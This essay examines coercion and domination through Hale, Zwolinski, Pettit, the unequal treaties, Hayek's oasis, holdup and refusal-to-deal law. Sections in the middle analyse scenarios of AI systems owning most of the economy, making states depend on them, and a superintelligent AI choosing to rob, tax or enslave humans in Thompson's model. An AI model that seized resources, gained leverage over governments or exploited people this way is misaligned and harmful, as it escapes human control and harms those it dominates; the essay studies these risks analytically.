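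The law can also protect property without giving its owner the bargaining power that usually goes with it. In a Minnesota case that Hale describes, the owners of a ship kept it moored to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court awarded the dock's owner $500, but suggested that he couldn't lawfully have cast the ship adrift. If he could have, he might have demanded almost the full value of the ship to let it stay, since its owners would probably have lost it otherwise.

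### Zwolinski's objection

Hale's argument has recently become popular again, both with progressive legal scholars and with conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari, who use it to criticise capitalism. In *Are markets coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026) argues that it can't support their criticism.

Zwolinski first applies the argument to rights over one's own body. These are also rights to exclude, the state enforces them, and they limit what other people can do. If these features make property coercive, then someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it, and someone who refuses sex coerces the person who wants it. Zwolinski takes this as a reductio of the theory.

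A defender could say that the theory covers only powers the law creates, and Hale did write that the law neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold their labour. Zwolinski answers that Hale called this power coercive anyway, that the law protects bodies at least as firmly as property, and that exempting "natural" powers would bring back the moral judgements Hale wanted to avoid. The first answer is enough, and Hale's remark about labour is doubtful anyway, since a slave's power to stop working depends a great deal on the law.

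The second objection is that if every arrangement only moves coercion around, there is as much of it in Sweden as in North Korea, and the concept can't help anyone choose between them. Zwolinski thinks Hale's modern admirers contradict themselves when they criticise markets for being coercive but defend regulation as no more coercive than the market it replaces. The criticism works only if coercion is a special fault of markets, which is incompatible with the defence.

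Zwolinski keeps the descriptive half of the theory. He agrees that property coerces, in the sense that owners with the state behind them limit other people's options. How much this matters is a separate question, and the answer comes in degrees. It depends on three factors:

- **Importance of the options lost.** Losing the chance to earn a living matters more than losing access to a luxury.
- **Availability of alternatives.** A worker with one possible employer is in a much worse position than a worker with dozens.
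- **Directness of compulsion.** Forcing someone to labour takes control of their body and subjects them to another person's arbitrary will, which philosophers call domination. A landowner who keeps strangers out usually has no relationship with them at all.

In a company town, the only employer offers subsistence wages for hazardous work, and anyone who refuses faces destitution. Zwolinski rates this high on all three factors, because the worker's survival is at stake, she has no other employer to turn to, and the employer can fire her at will and largely controls her daily life. Even Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, accepted that a sole employer's power could be coercive in such conditions.

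Zwolinski also considers a labour market with many employers, wages above subsistence, unemployment insurance and a basic safety net. People still have to work for a living, so the importance of the lost options is moderate, but the other two factors are low. There is still coercion, but it has much less moral significance. He considers this a better defence of markets than denying that they coerce anyone, because it explains why competition is preferable to monopoly.

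### Clearing the ground

Hale could accept most of this. He was answering people who rejected the alternatives to markets because they were coercive, and he didn't claim that coercion was a reason to reject markets either. Samuels quotes a letter from Hale's former student Edward Godfrey, who enjoyed the course and thought it "clears away vast stretches of underbrush", but felt that Hale was still groping for something to plant there. This describes the argument well, because it removes one bad reason for leaving property alone, that doing so coerces nobody, and leaves the decision to be made on other grounds.

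Zwolinski grants that the argument had real force when Hale used it this way. The kidney case is also a weak objection to it. If "coercion" carries no condemnation, saying that a person who keeps her kidney coerces the patient is strange, but it doesn't imply that she should give it up.

Hale also distinguished between degrees of coercion more than his 1923 essay suggests. In the later essay, he writes that the pressures that make people work for wages are usually far more tolerable than slavery, and that the restrictions on each person's liberty should be as tolerable as we can make them. A footnote discusses an English judge's decision to enforce the film star Bette Davis's agreement not to act for anyone but Warner Brothers. English courts wouldn't have enforced a promise to do no other work of any kind, because fear of starvation would then have driven her back to the studio. Hale says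 the difference lies in the degree of pressure, which is close to Zwolinski's point about alternatives. But Hale never turned these remarks into a method for deciding which coercion to worry about, and Zwolinski's factors are at least a start on one.

### If AI systems owned most of the economy

Suppose AI systems have lawfully bought most farms, factories and power stations, and human courts and police still enforce the law. A human who owns nothing must accept some owner's terms, as Hale's worker must, but she has much less to bargain with than that worker does.

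Hale measures a worker's coercive power by how far production would fall if he left and the marginal worker took his place. Imagine a factory that earns 100 a day before paying its human operator, and 97 after all costs if an AI system replaces her. The owner would pay her at most 3, so if she needs 20 to live, they can't make a deal that would support her. Earlier factory owners at least had to feed their workers to keep them productive, but an owner who doesn't need workers lacks even that reason. Customers can put pressure on an owner by withholding their cash, but she can't do that if she has none. Humans who had kept some land or shares would be in a better position, because the owners might still want those assets.

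The humans would still have political power. The AI systems keep their farms only because officials keep other people off them, and a legislature could tax the farms to give everyone an income. The state already uses force to protect the farms, so Hale's argument answers the objection that the tax would bring coercion into a peaceful economy. The argument doesn't show that the tax would be fair or sensible.

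On Zwolinski's factors, this kind of ownership would be a very serious concern without a guaranteed income, because people would lose access to what they need to survive and would have few alternatives. It is less clear how the third factor applies, since the owners might keep people out without ever giving them an order. Zwolinski assigns no weights to the factors, but the first two ought to be enough for serious concern when they are this extreme. It would be strange to worry much less about someone who starves because the owners keep them out than about someone the owners let in and overwork.

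If everyone has an adequate income, the case looks more like his labour market with a safety net, except that competition no longer protects anyone. A thousand rival AI firms give a worker no alternatives if none of them will hire her. Her position depends almost entirely on the income, and therefore on whether the state can keep collecting the tax that funds it.

### When the enforcers need the owners

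Hale's discussion of a wartime contract shows that a government's legal powers can be worth much less than they appear. During the First World War, the United States needed ships quickly, and Bethlehem Steel agreed to build them on terms that gave it a 22% profit. The government later claimed it had signed under duress, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1942. Justice Black thought the government hadn't been helpless, because it could have taken over the shipyards and drafted their staff.

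Justice Frankfurter disagreed. He wrote that, in practice, two officials had made the contracts, and they had no choice because they needed the ships and Bethlehem had to build them. In his view, taking over the company was a legal alternative but not an actual one, and Bethlehem knew it. Hale thought this an effective answer and called the idea that governments are too powerful to suffer duress "dubious".

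A state that relied on AI owners to run its tax system, electricity supply and police communications could be in those officials' position all the time. The legislature could still pass the tax, but the state would need the owners' cooperation to collect it from them. This could happen without any property changing hands or anyone breaking a law, so a test like Nozick's might show no change.

Samuels emphasises that Hale saw owners as a kind of private government, which public government had to keep in check. If officials can't act without the owners, that check is gone. Zwolinski's third factor would change as well. He treats exclusion from property as indirect because it works through impersonal rules. Once the owners can influence when officials apply or waive those rules, everyone else is exposed to the owners' discretion, and the coercion becomes more serious even though the owners and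 the statutes haven't changed.

This dependence is a matter of degree. Governments already rely on large taxpayers and arms manufacturers but still tax and regulate them. Whether a state can do the same to the owners depends on how well it could manage without their services, and for how long. If it kept its own power stations and enough staff who could work without the owners' systems, it could still enforce a tax that the owners disliked. The owners, in turn, need the state's protection only if they can't defend their property themselves.

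## Trade between parties when one could use force instead

An owner strong enough to defend its property without the police may also be strong enough to take other people's. If it buys from them instead, its ability to take their property still affects the price, even if it never mentions that ability.

Suppose a stronger party wants a piece of land that is worth 60 to its owner and 100 to itself. If the owner can safely refuse, he will accept no less than 60, and an even split of the surplus gives a price of 80. Now suppose the stronger party could seize the land, losing soldiers and equipment worth 30 and doing the owner a further 10 of damage. Without a deal, the stronger party would now get 70 instead of 0, and the owner would get −10 instead of 60, because he would lose the land and suffer the damage. A peaceful sale avoids the 40 in combined losses from fighting. If they split that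 saving evenly, each ends up 20 better off than if they had fought, so the price is 10.

This price depends only on what a war would cost each side, so the owner would still sell for 10 even if the land were worth 90 to him. Each extra unit of cost to the stronger party raises the price by half a unit, so the owner has a reason to build fortifications even if nobody ever attacks him.

An owner can feel forced to sell even if the stronger party makes no threat. A polite request to name his price is enough, because he will realize that the other party could take the property by force. This isn't coercion on Nozick's account, which requires a threat. Anderson's account, which looks at differences in power, fits the case better.

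### Pettit on domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has an unchecked power to interfere in their lives. He calls being subject to such a power domination, whether or not anyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master is well-meaning and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and please him. Pettit would say that the slave has only become better at coping with a master. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that the power to make them pay one penny was also the power to make them pay their last.

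A threat is something one person does to another at a particular time, whereas domination is a lasting relationship that may involve no proposal and no ill will. The two therefore have different remedies. A robber can end a threat by withdrawing it, but Pettit thinks a master can't end his domination by promising to be gentle, because he could change his mind. Pettit concludes that something outside the master has to limit his power.

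One person can also threaten another without dominating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a case by the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke in which a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he can do what he likes to the slaveholder, but the law and almost everyone around them would support the slaveholder. Gädeke says the robber is still the one who is dominated.

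Critics complain that Pettit's definition makes domination far too common. A large, kind man could beat up most of the people he meets, and a persuasive one could talk gullible people out of their savings. One reply is that a person dominates others only if he could interfere with them without facing penalties. By this standard, the large man doesn't dominate his neighbours if the police would arrest him for assault. It is less clear whether a powerful country dominates a weak neighbour, since there may be nobody to punish the powerful country.

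Another objection is that Pettit has only renamed insecurity, because what is bad about having a master is the risk that he will interfere. The land sale suggests otherwise. There is hardly any risk of war, because both sides prefer to settle, but the owner still gets 70 less than he would have if the stronger party had been unable to attack. A critic could answer that the owner would certainly suffer interference if he refused, and that this already makes him less free. Even so, counting only actual attacks would miss his loss.

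### The unequal treaties

In the nineteenth century, Western governments used warships to obtain trade agreements in East Asia, a practice known as gunboat diplomacy. The Chinese later called these agreements the unequal treaties.

In 1839 China's Qing government destroyed opium belonging to British merchants while enforcing its ban on the drug. Britain sent a naval expedition to demand compensation. In January 1841 negotiators for the two sides drafted an agreement that would have given Britain Hong Kong and six million dollars, but both governments rejected it. By August 1842 British warships were ready to attack Nanjing, and the Qing negotiators signed the Treaty of Nanking aboard one of them, HMS *Cornwallis*. The treaty required China to give up Hong Kong, pay twenty-one million dollars, open five ports to British merchants and charge them duties at fixed rates. A supplementary treaty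 in 1843 exempted British subjects from Chinese courts and promised Britain any privilege that China later granted to another country. British troops occupied an island off Amoy, one of the five ports, until China finished paying in 1845.

Japan signed its treaties without fighting a war. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter from the president. The letter asked for trade, supplies for American ships and good treatment for shipwrecked sailors. Perry said he would come back for an answer and returned the next February with a larger squadron. The Convention of Kanagawa, signed in March 1854, opened two ports to American ships for coal and provisions and allowed the United States to station a consul in Japan.

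The consul, Townsend Harris, wanted a full commercial treaty, but he spent most of his time in Japan without a fleet to support him. He argued that Britain and France, which were fighting China again, would soon arrive with fleets and demand more than he was asking. In July 1858 the Japanese signed his treaty on board the USS *Powhatan* in Edo Bay. It opened Kanagawa and four other places to trade, fixed Japan's tariffs and put Americans in Japan under their own consular courts. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France obtained similar treaties within a few months.

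The Treaty of Nanking was obviously coerced, but Harris's treaty is harder to classify. He didn't command the British fleet, so his remarks about it were arguably a warning rather than a threat, and Japan may well have been wise to sign with him first. But he used the danger Japan faced from other countries to obtain terms it would otherwise have refused. Japan's alternative to signing was already so bad that he didn't need to threaten anyone, and his own country had sent warships there four years earlier.

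The terms lasted for decades. Japan ended the consular courts in 1899 and regained control of its tariffs in 1911. China recovered its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their exemption from Chinese courts only in 1943, a century after the supplementary treaty.

Historians disagree about the economic effects. Some emphasise that fixed low tariffs deprived both governments of revenue and prevented them from protecting new industries, and that China also had to pay large indemnities. Others emphasise the banks, shipping and foreign technology that came through the treaty ports, or the higher prices that Japanese silk producers got once they could export. Some also argue that foreign trade was too small a part of China's large economy to do much good or harm. Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline, since the effects on Japan depend on whether we compare it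 after 1858 with a Japan that stayed closed or with one that opened its ports when it chose and set its own tariffs. Even if the treaties made both countries richer, that wouldn't show that they had agreed freely, just as the landowner's gain of 20 doesn't show that he did.

It is also unclear whose freedom was at stake, since neither government represented its people. In Pettit's view, only representative states have a valid claim against domination by other states. In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) replies that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their fundamental power to decide how they are governed. Japan's later history supports her view. The government that signed Harris's treaty fell in 1868, and Japan had an elected parliament from 1890, but the country still couldn't set its own tariffs for another two decades.

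### Treaties under international law

Before the First World War, a treaty was generally valid even if one state signed only because another had defeated it. Lawyers made an exception for personal threats against the negotiator. The general rule began to change after 1928, when many governments renounced war as an instrument of policy, and the United Nations Charter later prohibited the threat or use of force between states.

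The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980, includes the new rule. Article 52, as reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, makes a treaty void if it was procured by the threat or use of force "in violation of the principles of international ..." in the UN Charter. A peace treaty that a victim of aggression obtains by lawful self-defence can therefore be valid. As in Nozick's definition of voluntary choice, the test is whether the stronger side had a right to do what it did.

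The rule would void the Treaty of Nanking if Britain obtained it today, and probably Perry's convention too. The rule didn't void either agreement retroactively, because lawyers normally judge a treaty by the law in force when the parties made it.

The main dispute at the conference that drafted the Convention, in 1968 and 1969, was about economic pressure. A group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Many of them had only recently become independent, and a large trading partner could do them as much damage by cutting off trade as by sending a gunboat. Western governments objected that this definition was too vague and that a state could use it to escape almost any treaty it regretted.

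As a compromise, the conference left Article 52 unchanged and adopted a separate declaration. The declaration condemns the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty, but unlike Article 52, it doesn't make such a treaty void.

Both sides had a point. As Hale showed for private contracts, nearly every bargain involves a threat to withhold something, so a rule against economic pressure would need a way to tell which threats are acceptable, and the declaration doesn't include one. But the narrow rule leaves a large gap, because a state that can close its neighbour's only trade route can coerce it with little need for military force.

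Article 52 may also fail to cover the unspoken pressure in the land sale. If a weak state signs because it knows what its neighbour's army could do, it may be hard to prove that the neighbour made a threat. The rule is aimed at threats and violence and does not cover most domination.

### Thompson's superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when an AI that could rob humans would choose not to. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes that the AI cares nothing for human welfare and wants as much as possible of some resource, such as zinc for making paperclips. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI buys the zinc. He then considers an AI that is too strong to punish.

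In one version, several equally strong AI systems control different areas, and humans can move part of their production from one area to another. The local AI can take everything, or it can skim an amount small enough that people stay. If it takes everything, they leave permanently and it gets much less from then on. Call its payoff from taking everything *S*, its payoff from skimming *T*, and its payoff in each period after people leave *s*. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI skims if

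*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, for example, it skims when *δ* is at least 0.5.

Thompson next considers a single dominant AI that nobody can escape. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. If the AI takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce much next year, so its income falls just as if they had fled. The AI will therefore tax them moderately if it is patient enough, under the same condition as before.

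Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could survive for a thousand years might still expect to lose power soon to a rival or a newer system, which would give it a reason to take what it can now.

The AI never buys anything in these two versions because Thompson ranks trade below stealing for it, even when people have fled or stopped producing much and there is little to steal. So its only real choice is how much to take.

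In the last version, trade becomes possible again. An AI now has only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because it is one of many AI systems with a weak claim to the same zinc. Humans move first. If they produce a large amount, it will steal the lot. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is so little to steal that the AI would rather ignore them, but it could also pay them in advance to produce more. Let *E* be the value of trade to the AI, *I* the value of ignoring humans, and *β* its discount for having to wait for the zinc. It pays in advance if

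*β* ≥ *I*/*E*.

Suppose trade is worth 60 to the stronger party and ignoring humans is worth 30. The stronger party then pays as long as it values later delivery at least half as much as immediate delivery. Humans deliver because otherwise it would come back and take what little they have.

Thompson writes that human welfare gets steadily worse from case to case, but his payoffs don't show this.

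| Version | Humans' outcome if the AI is patient | Humans' outcome if it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI systems | Small loss every period | Large loss once, then a medium loss every period |
| One dominant AI with a lasting stake | Small loss every period | Large loss every period |
| An AI with one chance to take | Best payoff in the model | Subsistence, and the AI ignores them |

Losing the ability to leave hurts humans only if the AI is impatient. In the last version of Thompson's model, humans do better than in either of the other versions if the AI is patient, and they avoid being robbed even if it is impatient. The payoffs aren't fully comparable, though, because in this version Thompson ranks trade above stealing from people who have little. A safer conclusion is that the worst outcomes in his model require an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

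### What humans could withhold

The last version relies on the fact that nobody can steal something that doesn't exist yet. Producers can withhold output without a general strike, because each one, whatever the others do, has a reason not to build up a surplus that the AI would take.

A stronger party's interest in future trade protects only what people have yet to produce. Land, mines and factories already exist, so an AI that wanted zinc could take the mine. Britain had a reason not to ruin China because it wanted Chinese trade to continue, but it still took Hong Kong.

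The AI could also force people to work. Thompson's model doesn't include the option of punishing people for producing too little, though a party that can take anything it likes could presumably do that too. In his conclusion, he discusses slavery and argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. He also calls the AI's self-interest a shield against gratuitous cruelty. Self-interest would discourage cruelty that reduces output, but it would also give the AI a reason to use any cruelty that increases output.

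An AI might not need human output. Thompson answers with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The AI's computing power might be better used for designing nanomachines than for making zinc. But it would have reason to buy zinc from humans only if theirs costs less than the alternatives, including zinc from machines it could build for the purpose. As those alternatives improve, the value of ignoring humans rises. If that value went from 30 to 57 in the earlier example, *β* would have to be at least 0.95, and at 60 no amount of patience would be enough. Humans would then be left at subsistence if the AI had no other use for their land.

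Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that humans might bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer, since he assumes that the AI doesn't rely on anything humans produce.

When the AI pays in advance, the model allows it to return and take what humans have if they break their promise, but the game ends if they keep it. An AI that is able to return could also take back its payment once it had the zinc. Humans would be safe only if they had already used up the payment or put it out of reach, or if the AI wanted to deal with them again, in which case the trade would no longer be a one-time exchange. The model also gives humans the same income whether or not they do the work, so it leaves out an obvious reason to break the promise.

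Even if all these assumptions hold, the AI still has the power to take what humans have. Competition between AI systems limits how each uses that power, and on most accounts of domination, people are less dominated if they can leave easily. But humans in Thompson's model can choose only which AI skims from them, much as Hale's worker can choose only which owner to work for.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, because people would then produce more. The political theorist Frank Lovett has argued that known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people subject to them had no say in making them. Rival AI systems might be able to enforce such a schedule on each other, but a single dominant AI could cancel its own whenever it liked.

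## Monopoly control of what the other side cannot do without

The AI in Thompson's model can take what people have. The owner of the only supply of something people need can get a similar result without taking anything, by selling only on extreme terms.

Hayek thought that ordinary sellers and employers coerce nobody, but in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he made an exception for a monopolist who controls something others cannot do without, as he did for the company town. In his example, people settle at an oasis, assuming they can always buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they have to do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands or die of thirst. Hayek called this "a clear case of coercion".

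Hayek limited the exception: a seller's terms can be coercive only if the seller's services are crucial to the buyer's existence or to "the preservation of what I most value". *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* (1980) quotes and criticises this condition. A famous painter who charges a huge fee for a portrait is also a monopolist, but his terms aren't coercive under the condition because his customer can do without the portrait.

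The second half of the condition is its weak point. If a man on his deathbed lived only for the sight of his portrait, the painter would count as coercing him. Hayek answered by asking what would affect a normal, average person, but according to the 1980 article, somebody would then have to decide who is average. Dropping the second half would be simpler and would bring Hayek close to Olsaretti's objective standard.

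The article also argues that the spring's owner harms no one, because he is withholding a benefit, he didn't dry up the other spring, and the settlers' assumption about the price wasn't a contract. It adds that if there were three owners who didn't collude, and the cheapest charged $50,000 a cup, the settlers would still die, yet Hayek couldn't blame a monopoly. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because three real competitors with plenty of water would undercut each other until people could afford it.

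In *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a book chapter reprinted in Mises Daily, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argues that freedom to make an exchange includes freedom not to make it. He thinks Hayek must count either only violence and threats of violence as coercion, or every refusal to exchange as well. Under the second definition, he argues, patients could force a doctor at gunpoint to treat them.

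Rothbard borrows two further objections from Ronald Hamowy, another critic of Hayek. First, a "reasonable" price might mean the competitive price, but nobody can work that out without competition. Second, the owner might consider the spring sacred and refuse to sell at any price. On Hayek's definition he wouldn't be coercing the settlers, because he wouldn't be making them do anything, but they would be worse off than if he charged them a very high price.

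Hayek later added that a coercer must leave the other person worse off, in that person's view, than they would have been without the coercer's action. This makes the case of the spring harder to classify, because the answer again depends on the baseline. The settlers are better off if the owner's action is offering water at a terrible price, but worse off if it is keeping them away from the water.

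But a law could make the owner sell water at a regulated price without forcing anyone to work and without applying to painters, so we don't have to choose between Rothbard's two extremes. The doctor is a harder case because the remedy would be forced labour. Hamowy's question about the price is harder to answer, and courts have struggled with it too.

### Holdup

Hayek's settlers are in a weak position because they need water and because they have already moved to the oasis. If they had negotiated the price before moving, they could still have gone somewhere else. Economists call it holdup when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it can't take elsewhere. Holdup can happen even to a company whose survival isn't at stake.

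Suppose an investor can spend 40 on a machine that will yield 100, but only with an input that costs its owner 10 to supply. The project creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. If the two sides agree to split the surplus evenly before the investor buys the machine, the price of the input is 35 and each side gains 25.

If they bargain afterwards, the investor has already spent the 40 and can't get it back by refusing a deal, so it no longer affects the price. They have 100 − 10 = 90 to divide. An even split gives each side 45, at a price of 55. After subtracting the 40 it spent, the investor gains only 5, while the owner gains 45.

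More generally, if the investor gets a share *α* of the 90, its gain is

90*α* − 40,

which is negative if *α* is below 4/9. An investor that expected to get a third would receive 30 and lose 10, so it wouldn't buy the machine. The surplus of 50 would be lost. The owner would get nothing, although it would have been happy to promise a lower price if the investor could have relied on the promise.

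Holdup can also make a project too small. If spending another 10 on the machine would add 15 to its yield, the extra spending is worthwhile. But with an even split, the investor would pay the whole 10 and get back only 7.5.

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) measured the amount at risk as the difference between what an asset earns with its present partner and what it would earn with the next best one. In their example, a publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, and another publisher would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can therefore cut its daily payment by almost $2,000 before the owner would switch. The owner of an expensive asset can face little risk of such a cut if several customers would pay about the same for it.

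The same is true of inputs. Suppose a second supplier would sell the investor the input for 30. After buying the machine, the investor can get 70 by buying from the second supplier, so dealing with the first owner adds only 20. If they split the 20 evenly, the price is 20 and the investor gains 40 instead of 5, even though the investor never buys from the second supplier.

Competition at the start doesn't prevent holdup. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson described a "fundamental transformation" in which a buyer begins with many possible suppliers and ends up depending on one. A firm might choose among a dozen suppliers, but once it has built its factory around one, the other eleven are much less useful to it.

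The investor can guard against this with a long-term contract that fixes the price at 35 before he buys the machine. If a court will enforce the contract, the owner can't demand 55 later. This works well for a simple input with a stable cost. But suppose the cost of supplying the input rises from 10 to 50. It is still worth supplying, since the machine yields 100 with it and nothing without it. But the owner now loses 15 on the sale, so he has a reason to deliver late or badly.

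The contract could let the price rise with the owner's costs, but the owner might then exaggerate them. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1988) studies contracts that depend on things both parties can see but neither can prove to a court. If the parties can't write enforceable terms about these things, they may have to renegotiate after the investment, which the contract was supposed to prevent.

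A long contract can also expose the other side to exploitation. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's main historical example is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years at cost plus 17.6%. They argue that demand grew unexpectedly, Fisher took advantage of the formula, and General Motors solved the problem by buying the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase later examined the history and concluded that Fisher hadn't taken advantage of General Motors, so the formula could have caused the problem but may not have.

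In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and Moore treat ownership as the right to decide what happens to an asset when no contract settles the matter. An investor that owned the input wouldn't have to share the 90 with a separate owner. But if improving the input depended on the former owner's effort, that person might now put in less effort for fear of being held up in turn. Hart and Moore roughly recommend giving ownership to the party whose investment matters more.

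Holdup often isn't coercive. An investor that can afford to lose 40 has an acceptable alternative to paying 55, so it pays voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense, however unfair the demand is. Contract law nevertheless sometimes treats such a demand as economic duress. Hayek's settlers are in a much worse position, because they would die if they refused the owner's price.

### When a court can order access

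In unusual cases, competition law makes a monopolist deal with a company it would rather refuse. An old U.S. Department of Justice chapter on refusals to deal traces the general right to choose one's trading partners to the Supreme Court's 1919 *Colgate* decision. That decision made an exception for refusals meant to create or maintain a monopoly.

American lower courts developed another exception for "essential facilities". One of its sources is a 1912 case in which the Supreme Court required a group of railways that controlled the rail crossings and terminals at St Louis to open them to other railways on fair terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* describes the doctrine as a duty, which monopolists sometimes have, to share an input with companies in a related market where the monopolist also operates. Courts applying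 the doctrine usually ask whether the monopolist controls the facility, whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate it, and whether the monopolist refused access that it could feasibly have provided.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had served those competitors badly. The Court contrasted this with *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. Turning down profitable sales suggested that the company was giving up profit to hurt a rival.

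The Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon hadn't dealt with its rivals voluntarily before, so its behaviour didn't suggest a sacrifice like the one in *Aspen*. According to Mondaq, the Court also observed that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, which lower courts had crafted.

Its reasons partly resemble Hamowy's objection. A court that orders a sale may have to set the price and other terms, which judges aren't well placed to do. Forced sharing could also discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from building new facilities.

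European law has been more willing to intervene, but its classic test is demanding. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper publisher with a nationwide home-delivery network refused to deliver a competitor's paper. As Arnold & Porter (2025) recount, the Court of Justice of the European Union required the network to be indispensable to the competitor's business, with "no actual or potential substitute". *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* adds that an alternative counts even if it is less advantageous. The refusal must also be likely to eliminate all competition from the company that wants access, and have no objective justification.

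Later cases limited this test, but the two that Clifford Chance (2025) mentions did not involve an outright refusal of the kind in *Bronner*. In one, a dominant company made access impossible by destroying the asset. The other, *Google Shopping*, concerned how Google integrated other services rather than access itself.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 concerned JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel that let drivers find and reserve charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones, so Android Auto was hardly indispensable to it.

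The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that if a dominant company builds a platform for other companies to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if the platform only makes an app more attractive. The company can justify a refusal if access would be technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it may have to develop the necessary software within a reasonable time, in return for appropriate payment where the circumstances call for it. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the decision against Google, partly because an internal document suggested that the refusal was a policy choice and not a security measure.

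In each system, a court must find that the owner has monopoly power or a dominant position. The remaining requirements differ:

| Rule | Need for access | Effect of refusal | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US after *Trinko* | No settled Supreme Court test | Sacrifices profit to exclude a rival, as in *Aspen* | Legitimate business reason |
| EU under *Bronner* | No actual or potential substitute | Likely to eliminate the applicant's competition | Objective justification |
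| EU under *Android Auto* | Makes the applicant's product more attractive | Capable of hindering competition | Security, integrity or technical impossibility |

*A Landmark Judgment* questions whether the distinction between open and closed platforms will last, since almost every digital platform relies on outsiders. The first iPhone didn't run other companies' apps, for example, but it would be hard to call today's iPhone closed. The article also raises the concern that companies will invest less if they must share what they build. This is the holdup problem in reverse, because the platform's owner has already invested and a court may decide how much it can charge.

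These rules would do little for Hayek's settlers, who want to drink the water rather than compete with its owner. In *Trinko*, the US Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices isn't unlawful in itself. European law does prohibit dominant companies from imposing unfair prices, but a court would first have to decide what price was unfair. Governments often have a regulator set water and electricity prices in advance instead.

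### Dependence on AI and the Cursor dispute

A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model writes instructions that suit the model, tests the results and trains its staff, and it could lose these investments by switching. The supplier can exploit this only to the extent that the next best model is worse or switching is expensive. Computing power may be harder to replace, because building a data centre takes a long time. If an electricity company no longer employed anyone who could run the grid without a particular AI system, the company and its customers would be closer to the position of Hayek's settlers.

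A dispute over Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, illustrates a milder dependence. It was between companies run by people, so it isn't an example of AI systems controlling anyone. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

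OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks, but said it would supply no future models during that time.

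Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported. But he said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Anthropic, a competing supplier, said it would keep increasing the computing power behind its models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

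The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now has the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The agreement also strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

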